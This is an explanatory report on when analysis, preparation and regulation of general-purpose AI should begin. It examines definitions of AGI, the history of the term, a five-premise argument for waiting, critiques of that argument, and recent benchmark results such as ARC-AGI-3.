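# When Is It Timely to Discuss General-Purpose AI?

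## Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and the case for waiting

The founders of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 1950s and 60s mostly aimed for human-like general intelligence, as *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) recounts, but until very recently every AI system in practical use handled one task or a narrow range of tasks. This gap led to a long disagreement about when to analyse general AI, prepare for it or regulate it. Many researchers held that all of this should wait until narrow systems had matured. Others held that the research and the laws would take so long to produce that waiting would mean starting too late. The two camps have often used the same words to mean different things.

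### The terms

Narrow AI is AI built or trained for one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Baum and Villasenor (2023), in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, give the example of a chess program that plays extraordinarily well but can't help someone who wants an essay on the causes of the First World War. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) notes that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, rates as superhuman at Go but is not competent at anything else. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI*, when a narrow system's task changes even slightly, a person typically has to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it performs as well as it did.

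General-purpose AI is a model or system that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, though it need not match humans at all of them. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the familiar example. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality", can do many different tasks competently, and is suitable for other developers to integrate into a variety of their own applications. It excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before releasing them on the market. The definition does not refer to human performance, and its bar is low. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Taylor Wessing cites in its summary *EU AI Act*, treats a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and its developer trained it on a large amount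 of data by self-supervision, in which the model learns from raw data without human labels.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the sense used here, is AI that matches or surpasses people across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed wording, and definitions differ in substance. OpenAI's charter requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", whereas the three other definitions that Baum and Villasenor compare with it require only a level comparable to that of humans. *Artificial general intelligence*, an entry by the engineers' professional body IEEE, emphasises transfer, meaning that the system can apply what it learned in one setting to another without retraining for the new task. Since no undisputed AGI exists, any example has to be hypothetical. Gubrud (1997) gave an early one in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, imagining systems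 that could replace human brains in running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in surveys of AI researchers, is stricter still. It requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes manual work. Baum and Villasenor looked up the most common jobs in the United States in March 2023 and found cashiers, janitors, construction workers and bartenders near the top. Most of these jobs need far more manual dexterity than robots had at the time. A machine that passed every university examination but could not clean an office for less than a janitor's wage might well be AGI by a cognitive definition, but it would not be HLMI. The distinction is less clear in practice, because some writers also define general intelligence partly by paid work.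 *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one definition on which human-level AI implies that machines could do most of what people do for pay.

### General-purpose without being AGI

GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, shows that a system can be general-purpose and still fall short of AGI. Researchers who tested an early version reported that it could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting. It reportedly scored 163 on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and 1410 on the SAT, the college admission test. No chess engine can do any of this, and GPT-4 easily meets the European definition of general-purpose AI. Yet the same researchers called it an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, and Baum and Villasenor judged that year's systems nowhere near able to outperform people at most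 economically valuable work.

This is possible because breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind based a grading scheme on the same idea. They classed systems as narrow or general, then graded each against people. A competent system outperforms more than half of them, an expert one more than 90%, a virtuoso more than 99%, and a superhuman one everybody. Below "competent" is "emerging", for systems equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that the scheme rated ChatGPT as emerging.

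DeepMind calls that cell of the grid "emerging AGI", an unfortunate name because it applies the term AGI to systems that match only unskilled people. By the definitions above, such systems are general-purpose AI, not AGI. The scheme also doesn't specify how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one, so the boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is a matter of judgement. So is the boundary between general-purpose AI and AGI, and people still dispute whether the strongest models of 2026 have crossed it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that when NVIDIA's chief executive and OpenAI's president said in September that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition or a test.

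### Where the term AGI came from

Gubrud's 1997 paper contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence", but it was about arms races and hardly anyone in AI noticed. The term that spread was coined separately. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he knew that title was too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel did not love the name, but the book came out under it in 2005. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after adopting the phrase.

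The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil already used an alternative term, "strong AI", which he contrasted with "narrow AI". Goertzel and Pennachin disliked "strong" because its natural opposite is "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" earlier for a different claim, about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

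The term reflected a disagreement about the direction of the field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had narrowed the field too far in the late 1990s and early 2000s by training computers to master single tasks, such as games, and losing sight of broadly capable machines. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s was taken for "a nutcase". Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, remembers the term as a pejorative, because it split researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on limited aims, and many of those aims, including game-playing, later helped the whole field advance.

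### Three activities with different clocks

People who say it is too early to talk about general AI may be objecting to any of three activities, and the right time for each may differ.

Analysis takes the fewest resources. It involves working out what general AI could do, what might go wrong, and how it would change work or war. Gubrud did this in 1997 using only trends in computing and the history of the nuclear arms race.

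Preparation takes more effort. It covers safety research, standards, institutions and law, and each has a lead time, which is how long before general AI arrives the work must start in order to be ready. Gubrud also wanted preparation, arguing that governments would find it much easier to agree on arms controls in peacetime than to halt a race already under way. A corporate example is the AI ethics board that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis made a condition of selling the company to Google.

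Then there is building the thing, which is what Goertzel and his circle wanted to get on with.

People combine these in different ways. Hassabis was building AGI and preparing for it at the same time. Gubrud analysed it and urged preparation, but was not interested in building it. In 2023, Baum and Villasenor were willing to analyse AGI in public and wanted only legislation to wait. They wanted lawmakers to wait until specific AGI systems exist, then study how people could misuse them, then check whether existing law, such as the American ban on employment discrimination, already covers the misuse, and only then consider new rules for any remaining gap.

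### The five premises

"The case for waiting" is this report's name for the general argument for postponing discussion of general-purpose AI. Its defenders rarely state all of it in one place, but combining what they have said gives an argument with five premises.

1. General systems will grow out of mature narrow ones, so there is nothing real to study yet. Chess programs, translation systems and X-ray readers are the early stages, and those who want to understand the later stage must let the early ones finish.
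2. General AI is far off. Estimates run from decades to thousands of years.
3. Clear signs will come in time. Even if nobody can name the date, people will see general AI approaching with enough years left to do what needs doing.
4. Work done before anyone knows the details is mostly wasted. Safety methods depend on how a system works, and good law depends on what it does and who uses it. Baum and Villasenor's objection to early regulation is of this sort: AGI escapes easy definition and will evolve in ways that nobody can predict.
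5. Early talk does harm. It draws money and attention away from the problems that existing systems already cause, tempts policymakers to write rules for imaginary machines, and pulls research towards the wrong goals.

Suppose general AI arrives in year T and some piece of preparation takes L years. The latest safe time to begin is then T − L. If T is forty years away and L is fifteen, the work can wait twenty-five years, but if T is ten years away, it should have started five years ago. Premise 2 makes T large. Premise 3 requires that we see the sign before T − L, which is harder to satisfy than seeing it before T. According to premises 1 and 4, a year of work done now achieves almost nothing, and according to premise 5, it also has a downside. If all five premises are true, waiting loses nothing and avoids that downside.

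A person can accept some of the claims in the case for waiting and reject others. Someone who expects general-purpose AI within ten years may still think that safety research on an unknown design is useless, and someone who expects it in two centuries may think that a little analysis now does no harm.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known short statement of the case for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. An interviewer for the news site Fusion asked him about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's fears that AI might wipe out humanity. The interview is available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and Siegel (2015) passed it on to readers of the robotics site Robohub on 27 February. Ng said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil, for the same reason that he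 did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Hundreds of years from now, he said, people on a colonised Mars might be dying of pollution, and others might ask how anyone could fail to care, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

He repeated the line for years, and its wording changed slightly. In 2015 he used it to explain why he did no preventive work, so it applied to preparation. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, heard him say at a conference in March 2016 that "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", which applies to analysis as well. In a passage quoted on Quotewise, the physicist Max Tegmark said the line eloquently expressed what he calls the techno-skeptic position.

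The comparison depends most on premises 2 and 4. Ng said that evil AI was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and that because it was so distant, he did not know how to work on it productively.

Ng's argument contains only part of premise 1. In a written answer on Quora, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet", so landing would have to come first, then settlement, then crowding. He therefore agreed that there was nothing real to study, but he did not claim that general systems would grow out of narrow ones. He told Fusion that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas, and he offered machine translation as evidence. The systems of 2015 had taken in practically all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated far worse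 than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way. His argument supports "nothing to study yet" through a break between narrow and general systems, rather than the gradual development described in premise 1.

Ng does not state premise 3 in the 2015 interview, although his image of a planet filling up suggests it, since this would happen slowly and the inhabitants would notice. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version in which he does state it, ending "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out." In the Quora answer, however, he wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough beyond existing methods and that "none of us can predict when there will be one."

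Ng made the claim of harm in premise 5 separately from the Mars comparison. He wrote on Quora that fears of killer AI were "already causing policy makers and leaders to misallocate resources to address a phantom". According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he also said that the hype about evil AI whitewashed a much more serious issue, the loss of jobs to automation.

Ng's target throughout was the idea of a machine that turns evil or becomes conscious, which is a narrower subject than general AI. He connected the two in an interview for Stanford News' *Stanford’s Robot Makers*, where he said that almost all recent projects were specialised, that general intelligence is what makes people picture killer robots, and that it might be hundreds or thousands of years away. But a general-purpose system can put people out of work without being evil or conscious, and Ng did not want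 anyone to wait on the issue of jobs.

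## Must narrow systems mature first?

Defenders of premise 1 tend to conflate a claim about evidence with a claim about method. The first is that a machine mastering chess or translation shows very little about how close anyone is to general AI. The second is that nobody can usefully study general AI until narrow systems have matured. The first claim has good support, but it does not establish the second, which needs its own argument.

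### What a narrow success shows

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that optimism about AI rested on what he called the first-step fallacy, which is to treat early success on an easy part of a problem as the first step on a continuous path to solving the whole. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, returned to the idea in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He observed that calling something a first step assumes that the last step will succeed. Early success does not justify that assumption, just as climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky by climbing further.

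Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) adds a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said AI's claims of progress were like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In Mitchell's version, the fallacy is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called Watson, its question-answering system, a first step into "cognitive systems", and others called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a step towards general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell identifies common sense as the obstacle people repeatedly fail to anticipate.

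Of the systems on her list, Deep Blue and Watson never grew into general systems, but some researchers now call GPT-3's successors AGI. An early success can be a real first step toward general AI, but it is a fallacy to infer this from the success alone. Dreyfus made a much stronger claim when he concluded that there is no reason to think AI is even possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that early successes regularly mislead because of a selection effect. People have in mind a list of feats that seem to need real intelligence, but they are unsure how much thinking each feat takes and how easily a machine could avoid that thinking. The feats that machines achieve first therefore tend to be those whose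 difficulty people had overestimated most. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, observers learned much more about chess than about progress in AI, because chess turned out to be playable without techniques that carry over to other problems.

As an invented example, suppose that before the match an observer gives a 10% chance that the field has made large general progress and, independently, a 30% chance that narrow methods are enough to win at chess. The computer wins if either is true and loses otherwise, so its chance of winning is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37%. After the win, the observer's probability of general progress rises to 0.10 ÷ 0.37, about 27%. The observer then reads how the machine works and learns that narrow methods were enough. Those methods would have produced the win with or without general progress, so the win is no longer evidence of general progress, and the probability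 returns to 10%.

The same reasoning can give the opposite result when the method is general. Yudkowsky had lost money betting against AlphaGo, and when he read how DeepMind had built it, he saw fairly general techniques applied to the special case of Go. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a transcript that MIRI published, he describes how DeepMind then made the program more general by simplifying it, which fits that reading. The company discarded the human Go experience and the features specific to reading a Go board, and the resulting architecture, AlphaZero, could learn chess as well. The evidence a narrow success provides therefore depends mostly on how the builders achieved it, and least on the fact that a machine beat a champion.

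Other writers use narrow AI as evidence that general AI is distant or unlikely. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* notes that researchers have had general intelligence in mind since the field began, but machines have won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without it, so perhaps people overrate the chance of general systems. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* observes that narrow programs usually took decades to go from below human skill to above it (about two for backgammon), and suggests that general AI will take some time too. But if the success of a hand-built backgammon program reveals little about general AI, its slow progress can't reveal much either. AI Impacts also acknowledges that board games are so similar that they could all be exceptions.

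### Why weak evidence is no reason to wait

If the sceptics are right that narrow successes show next to nothing about general AI, then more mature narrow systems will show next to nothing about it either. A perfected chess program would be as poor a guide to general intelligence as Deep Blue was. Premise 1 justifies waiting by assuming that narrow systems are early stages of a general one. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus called that assumption a fallacy, so anyone who agrees with them must reject this reason for waiting.

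There may be other reasons to wait. Ng's was that general AI would need ideas nobody had yet, which leaves researchers with no design to examine. But people can sometimes study a general machine before anyone has built one. In 1936, Alan Turing described a universal computing machine, which could carry out any computation that any machine of its kind could, and proved that there are problems no such machine can solve. The ENIAC, which *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) calls the first true general-purpose electronic computer, dates from 1945. Turing did not need to wait for the special-purpose calculating machines of his day to mature, and his results remained relevant after the ENIAC arrived.

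The analogy has a weakness, which is that Turing had an exact definition of computation and nobody has one for general intelligence. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a philosophy news site, doubts that Turing would have carried his notion of universality over to intelligence at all. The best case for a universal measure that he knows of is a 2007 paper by Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter. Their measure can be written as

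Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The sum runs over every computable environment. No one can calculate the result, because K is not computable, and many people reject the idea that intelligence is reward-gathering. The formula is still an analysis of general AI, and developing it did not depend on mature chess programs or X-ray readers.

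### The Lighthill report

The claim about method once had a large effect on British research. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. His 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, divided the field into three categories, labelled A, B and C.

Category A was advanced automation, or machines for specific practical jobs such as recognising printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. The results of both had been disappointing, but Lighthill thought they were worth supporting because each had a purpose outside AI, A in industry and C in biology and psychology. Category B was the general part. The letter stood for "bridge", because this work was meant to connect A and C, and also for "building robots", because much of it concerned machines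 that would see, plan and handle objects. Lighthill thought B had no purpose of its own and had failed as a bridge. He expected A and C to continue, each moving closer to its own subject, while B faded away.

His technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. A search program may cope in a toy world of a few blocks on a table, but the number of possibilities multiplies with each further object or step. If each chess position has about 35 legal moves, looking ahead five moves for each side means considering 35 to the tenth power, or nearly three million billion, sequences. Lighthill said that programs that avoided this did so because people had supplied them with detailed knowledge of one domain, so the programs that worked were narrow.

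John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and led the field at Stanford, replied in a review that the scheme left out AI as he understood it, which was the study of problem-solving and the structure of information independent of any application or of how brains do it. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) traces to McCarthy the search for solutions that do not depend on a narrow problem domain, one of the field's two early commitments. Such work will naturally seem to lack a purpose if a classification treats it only as a link between two other subjects. McCarthy added that AI researchers had worked on ways around the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, so it was not a new discovery.

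However, McCarthy also wrote that too much of the field suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes the result without identifying the mechanism that made it possible. This resembles Dreyfus's complaint about first steps, but McCarthy drew the opposite conclusion. Because researchers learn so little from a narrow demonstration alone, he wanted more study of general mechanisms, and sooner.

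The council cut its support for AI, and the research survived at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Public money returned on a large scale in 1983 with the Alvey programme, Britain's response to a Japanese project on advanced computers. The historian Jon Agar, who re-examined the affair in 2020, found that the council had steered Lighthill before he began, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays closely tied to practical problems. Much of the case against category B therefore came from a view about science in general. Lighthill was largely right about the programs of 1973, whose methods did not scale, but he concluded that the search for general methods should stop when he should have concluded that it needed to try other ones.

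### Nilsson and the return to general systems

By 1995 narrow work dominated the field in the United States as well. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build the early mobile robot Shakey, objected to this in *Eye on the Prize*, an article for *AI Magazine*. He wrote that the field's founders had wanted programs with the general problem-solving abilities of people, but their successors had moved to "performance programs", which were highly competent in one speciality and useless outside it. He urged a return to the original aim and believed that one was beginning. Goertzel's memory of how colleagues treated such ambitions in the 1990s suggests that Nilsson was early.

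Nilsson's view of how narrow and general systems fit together differed from premise 1. He expected general programs to use specialised ones as tools, much as accountants keep using calculators. A general system would need some good narrow tools to be useful, but it wouldn't have to wait for all of them and could add new ones later. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list using outside services among the things language models could do in 2023, so this part of his forecast has held up well.

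### Many services instead of one system

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that narrow systems might be enough by themselves. He calls the idea comprehensive AI services. He observes that developing AI is itself a set of tasks, such as gathering data, choosing a design, training it and testing the result, and that narrow systems can automate each of these. Once they have automated enough of them, people can ask for a new service whenever they need one, and the existing services will produce it. The collection can then take on any task, including unforeseen ones, although no single service is general. Each service performs a limited task with limited time and resources, and then stops.

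If Drexler is right, people who analyse general AI have often pictured the wrong kind of system. They have asked what a single machine with its own goals would try to do and whether anyone could control it. For a network of services, it is more useful to ask who may commission a service, what each service can access, how errors spread between them, and who controls the process that makes new ones. Drexler's model is consistent with the part of premise 1 that has general ability coming out of narrow systems, but it makes the rest of the premise harder to defend. No single day separates the narrow stage from the general one, and most of what there is to study, including the automation of AI research, is already present in part.

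One reply is that competition favors agents. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that a system which chooses its own actions will beat one that only answers requests, partly because it can also choose what data to gather and what to compute next. If so, customers will pay for agents even where bounded services would be safer. Another reply is that bounded services can be combined into an unbounded system. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe a test from DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into a million dollars online. It might research what sells, generate product designs, email a manufacturer, agree a contract and keep revising the advertisement. Each step could be a service in Drexler's sense, but the AI would be combining them to pursue a single goal over months.

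The record since 2019 only partly supports Drexler. Developers sell AI as many bounded services, and systems hand work to other systems. But many of these services run on one broadly trained model, an arrangement he thought unnecessary.

### What came first

Read as a prediction, premise 1 is that translation, chess and X-ray reading will mature before general systems arrive. Development took a different order because of a method called pretraining. A developer collects a huge amount of text, and a program repeatedly predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, and adjusts its parameters when it is wrong. The passages aren't labeled by task. But one may be an English sentence followed by its French version, and the program can predict the French well only if it can in some sense translate. Another may be a worked sum or a report that ends with a summary. Because the text contains traces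 of so many tasks, a program that gets better at predicting it also gets better at many of those tasks.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish pretrained models from narrow AI on a larger scale. Much of the effort in narrow AI goes into collecting and labelling examples for each task, and even a system trained on many tasks is limited to those its engineers had in mind. A pretrained model can take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, without further training. They call this in-context learning and say it extends the range of tasks from anything in the training data to "anything that can be described".

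Translation does not fit well with the view that narrow systems must mature first. The dedicated systems that Ng found poor in 2015 learned from paired English and Chinese texts. By 2023, according to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, general models could translate even between languages for which their training data contained no example translations. Much of the solution to translation came as a by-product of building general models, which did not grow out of mature translation systems.

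Meanwhile, other narrow problems remained open. The same two writers, though very enthusiastic about language models, conceded in 2023 that manual labour was still a major challenge for the most sophisticated AI. A robot that can clear a table and load a dishwasher in any kitchen is narrow in the ordinary sense, yet GPT-4, a general-purpose system, arrived before it. In a passage quoted by the AI newsletter Second Thoughts, the roboticist Hans Moravec had observed long before that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Part of the reason is probably data, since the internet holds a vast record of what people have written and almost no record of how they move their hands when doing chores.

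Work on narrow systems contributed to general-purpose AI. Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the chips that train these models descend from chips made for video games. But a method can spread from a narrow problem long before anyone solves that problem. Yudkowsky told Harris in 2018 that people who kept pushing on narrow AI might eventually "wander into AGI", by his guess about ten years later than people who were aiming for it. Developers such as OpenAI, whose charter is about AGI, were aiming for it, so watching narrow systems would have meant watching the wrong projects.

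A defender of premise 1 could answer that predicting the next word is itself a narrow task, so the general system did grow out of a narrow one. That description is defensible, but it doesn't support waiting, because the same training that made the model good at the narrow task also made it general. There was no interval between the two developments, and the waiting strategy depends on a long one in which to prepare.

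### Is general intelligence already here?

Some researchers go further and say that AGI has arrived, which would mean there is no reason to wait before discussing it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general in the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the languages they use, the kinds of input they accept and their ability to follow new instructions. They acknowledged that the models had many flaws, but noted that the ENIAC, an early general-purpose computer, did too. They recommended scoring systems on many dimensions instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, and thought that commentators resisted the word AGI partly because they were attached to rival theories or to the idea that humans are unique.

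Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, answered within weeks. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), they accused the pair of lowering the standard for AGI. The models of the time could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without inventing things. Marcus and Davis also argued that breadth of use is not general intelligence. Physicists built the World Wide Web to share papers, and people now use it for most kinds of commerce, but nobody calls it intelligent. They added that if transformers were AGI, roboticists and planners would use them for everything, but in 2023 most preferred other methods.

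The definitions used in this report resolve much of this disagreement, because they allow both sides to be right. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig show that the models of 2023 were general-purpose AI, while Marcus and Davis show that those models were unreliable, and so a long way from matching people across most cognitive tasks. The examples of failure have become outdated faster than the argument about breadth, which does not depend on any particular model.

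In February 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego revived the claim in a stronger form in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from the common idea that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and they judge machines as people judge one another, by accumulating evidence from behaviour. According to Johnson, who described the essay for the university, they arrange this evidence in three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, for which they could cite a 2025 experiment at the same university where judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary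 discovery, which few humans reach. They argue that the leading language models have passed the first two tiers and that it would be unfair to demand the third.

Philosophers replied on Daily Nous the same day. Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, because a look-up table could in principle hold a suitable answer to every possible typed conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. We infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, he argued, because we know that they produce it in roughly the way we do, and we know that a language model does not. Will Conner thought that the essay dealt too quickly with agency. It compares language models to the Oracle at Delphi, which could answer well without ever starting a conversation, but on one plausible view a general intelligence has to form new goals when its circumstances change. Daniel Story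 objected that the definition shifts, since Chen and colleagues begin with almost everything that humans can do cognitively but dismiss demands for bodies and movement as bias in favour of humans. *Turing cycles*, another reply, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of abilities, so that the answer to the essay's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

Story's objection matters most for timing because it concerns what the systems can do. Maudlin's matters less, though it may well be correct as philosophy, because a look-up table that did everyone's job would put everyone out of work even if it understood nothing. Lawmakers and safety researchers need to know what a system can do and how often it fails, and they can find that out without deciding whether to call it intelligent.

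For some purposes, people do have to decide whether AGI has arrived. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, as revised in October 2025, ties some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI and provides for an independent panel of experts to verify any claim that it has arrived. The panel will have to choose a definition, though researchers have not been able to agree on one. Others would drop the question. *Beyond the Turing Test*, from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, summarises an article in *Science* that rejects the picture of AI progress as a single ladder towards human level. The article proposes asking whether a system's mix of strengths and weaknesses suits a given role. Mitchell raised the same objection to the continuum with far less capable systems in mind.

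### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

The best-known recent test of generality is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It places a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. This comes close to testing the ability to learn something new. In other tests, pretraining on internet data can hide whether a system has that ability. Humans can solve all of the environments, while the best model at the time of release scored about 0.5 per cent.

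In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, the foundation reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. Both scores come from the same model, run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model each observation and manages what it can still refer back to. The foundation got the lower score with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and it treats that score as the figure for fair comparison. It got the higher score with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the running record it works from. Good record-keeping can matter a great deal in a long game, because a system that loses track of what it has already tried will repeat its mistakes.

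OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and *Expansión* reported a few days later that Marcus also disputed that it is. The foundation had good reason to be cautious, beyond the gap between the scores. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that even a score of 100% on the previous version of the test would not show that a system is AGI, whereas persistently low scores would show that progress was slow. The same is true of the new version. General intelligence requires the ability to learn unfamiliar games, but success at this is weak evidence that a system can run a clinic for a month. The selection argument may also apply, since the first test of general learning that a system passes could be one that was easier to get around than its designers supposed.

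Even so, the lower score is more than a hundred times the best result in March. A system that learns most of these games unaided, and also writes software and proves theorems, cannot plausibly be called a narrow system that has yet to mature.

### Coverage without adaptation

A more technical objection accepts all of these results. In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), Boris Kriuk argues that making models larger has produced "broader narrow intelligence". He names three properties that a bridge from narrow to general intelligence must have. The first is coverage, the ability to handle many tasks, and here he calls the success of scale triumphant. The second is autonomy of adaptation, which means that the system adjusts to a new task without a human retuning it. He finds only partial progress on this, because people still choose the prompt template, the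 size of the adjustments in further training and the material that the system retrieves. The third is structural adaptation, which means that the system changes its own form to fit the problem. He thinks scale has contributed almost nothing to this. For example, a transformer with 70 billion parameters remains a transformer even when a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, would suit the problem better.

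The two Astra scores give some support to Kriuk's second point, that the human contribution has moved rather than disappeared, because the 37-point difference between them came from software that people had designed around the model. His third point is weaker. A person who meets a problem suited to a decision tree can draw one on paper, and a language model can write one as a program and run it. If using tools counts as adaptation for people, as Nilsson thought it should for machines, it is hard to see why a general system would have to rebuild itself.

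Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his part in developing neural networks, shares the broader doubt. In September 2026, the French magazine *Alliancy* reported that he still held that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems on which it says language models have made "no progress at all", including reliability, planning at several levels and continual learning (learning after training has ended). That claim is hard to reconcile with the results on ARC-AGI-3, but a model that cannot retain what it learned last week does lack an ability that human employees have.

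If these critics are right, AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, and it could be a long way off. But their criticisms are themselves studies of general AI. In a section of his book titled "Why Direct Pursuit Is Premature", Kriuk gives advice about building AGI. He reaches it by analysing what a general system would need and testing the systems of 2026 against those needs.

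## Forecasts of when general AI will arrive

Premise 2, that general AI is far off, needs stronger support than the belief that general AI requires ideas nobody has had yet, though people who hold that belief often treat it as proof. Anyone who postpones a piece of preparation is assuming that general AI is very unlikely to arrive within that work's lead time, and a forecaster's average date doesn't show that.

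### Wrong in both directions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. That is close to the definition of HLMI, and nothing like it existed in 1985. In November 1970 *Life* magazine printed a bolder forecast in an article about Shakey, the robot that Nilsson had helped build. The article quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away, but according to Daniel Crevier's history of the field, Minsky maintained that the magazine had misquoted him.

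People who reject premise 2 have their own anecdotes about experts who thought a technology was far off shortly before it arrived. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in December 1903. Wilbur recounted this himself in a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, adding that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

In September 1933 *The Times* reported a speech in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Nine years later a team in Chicago ran the first nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford had been discussing the bombardment of atoms with particles, which he rightly considered a poor way to get energy. He did not foresee fission, a different process that nobody discovered until 1938.

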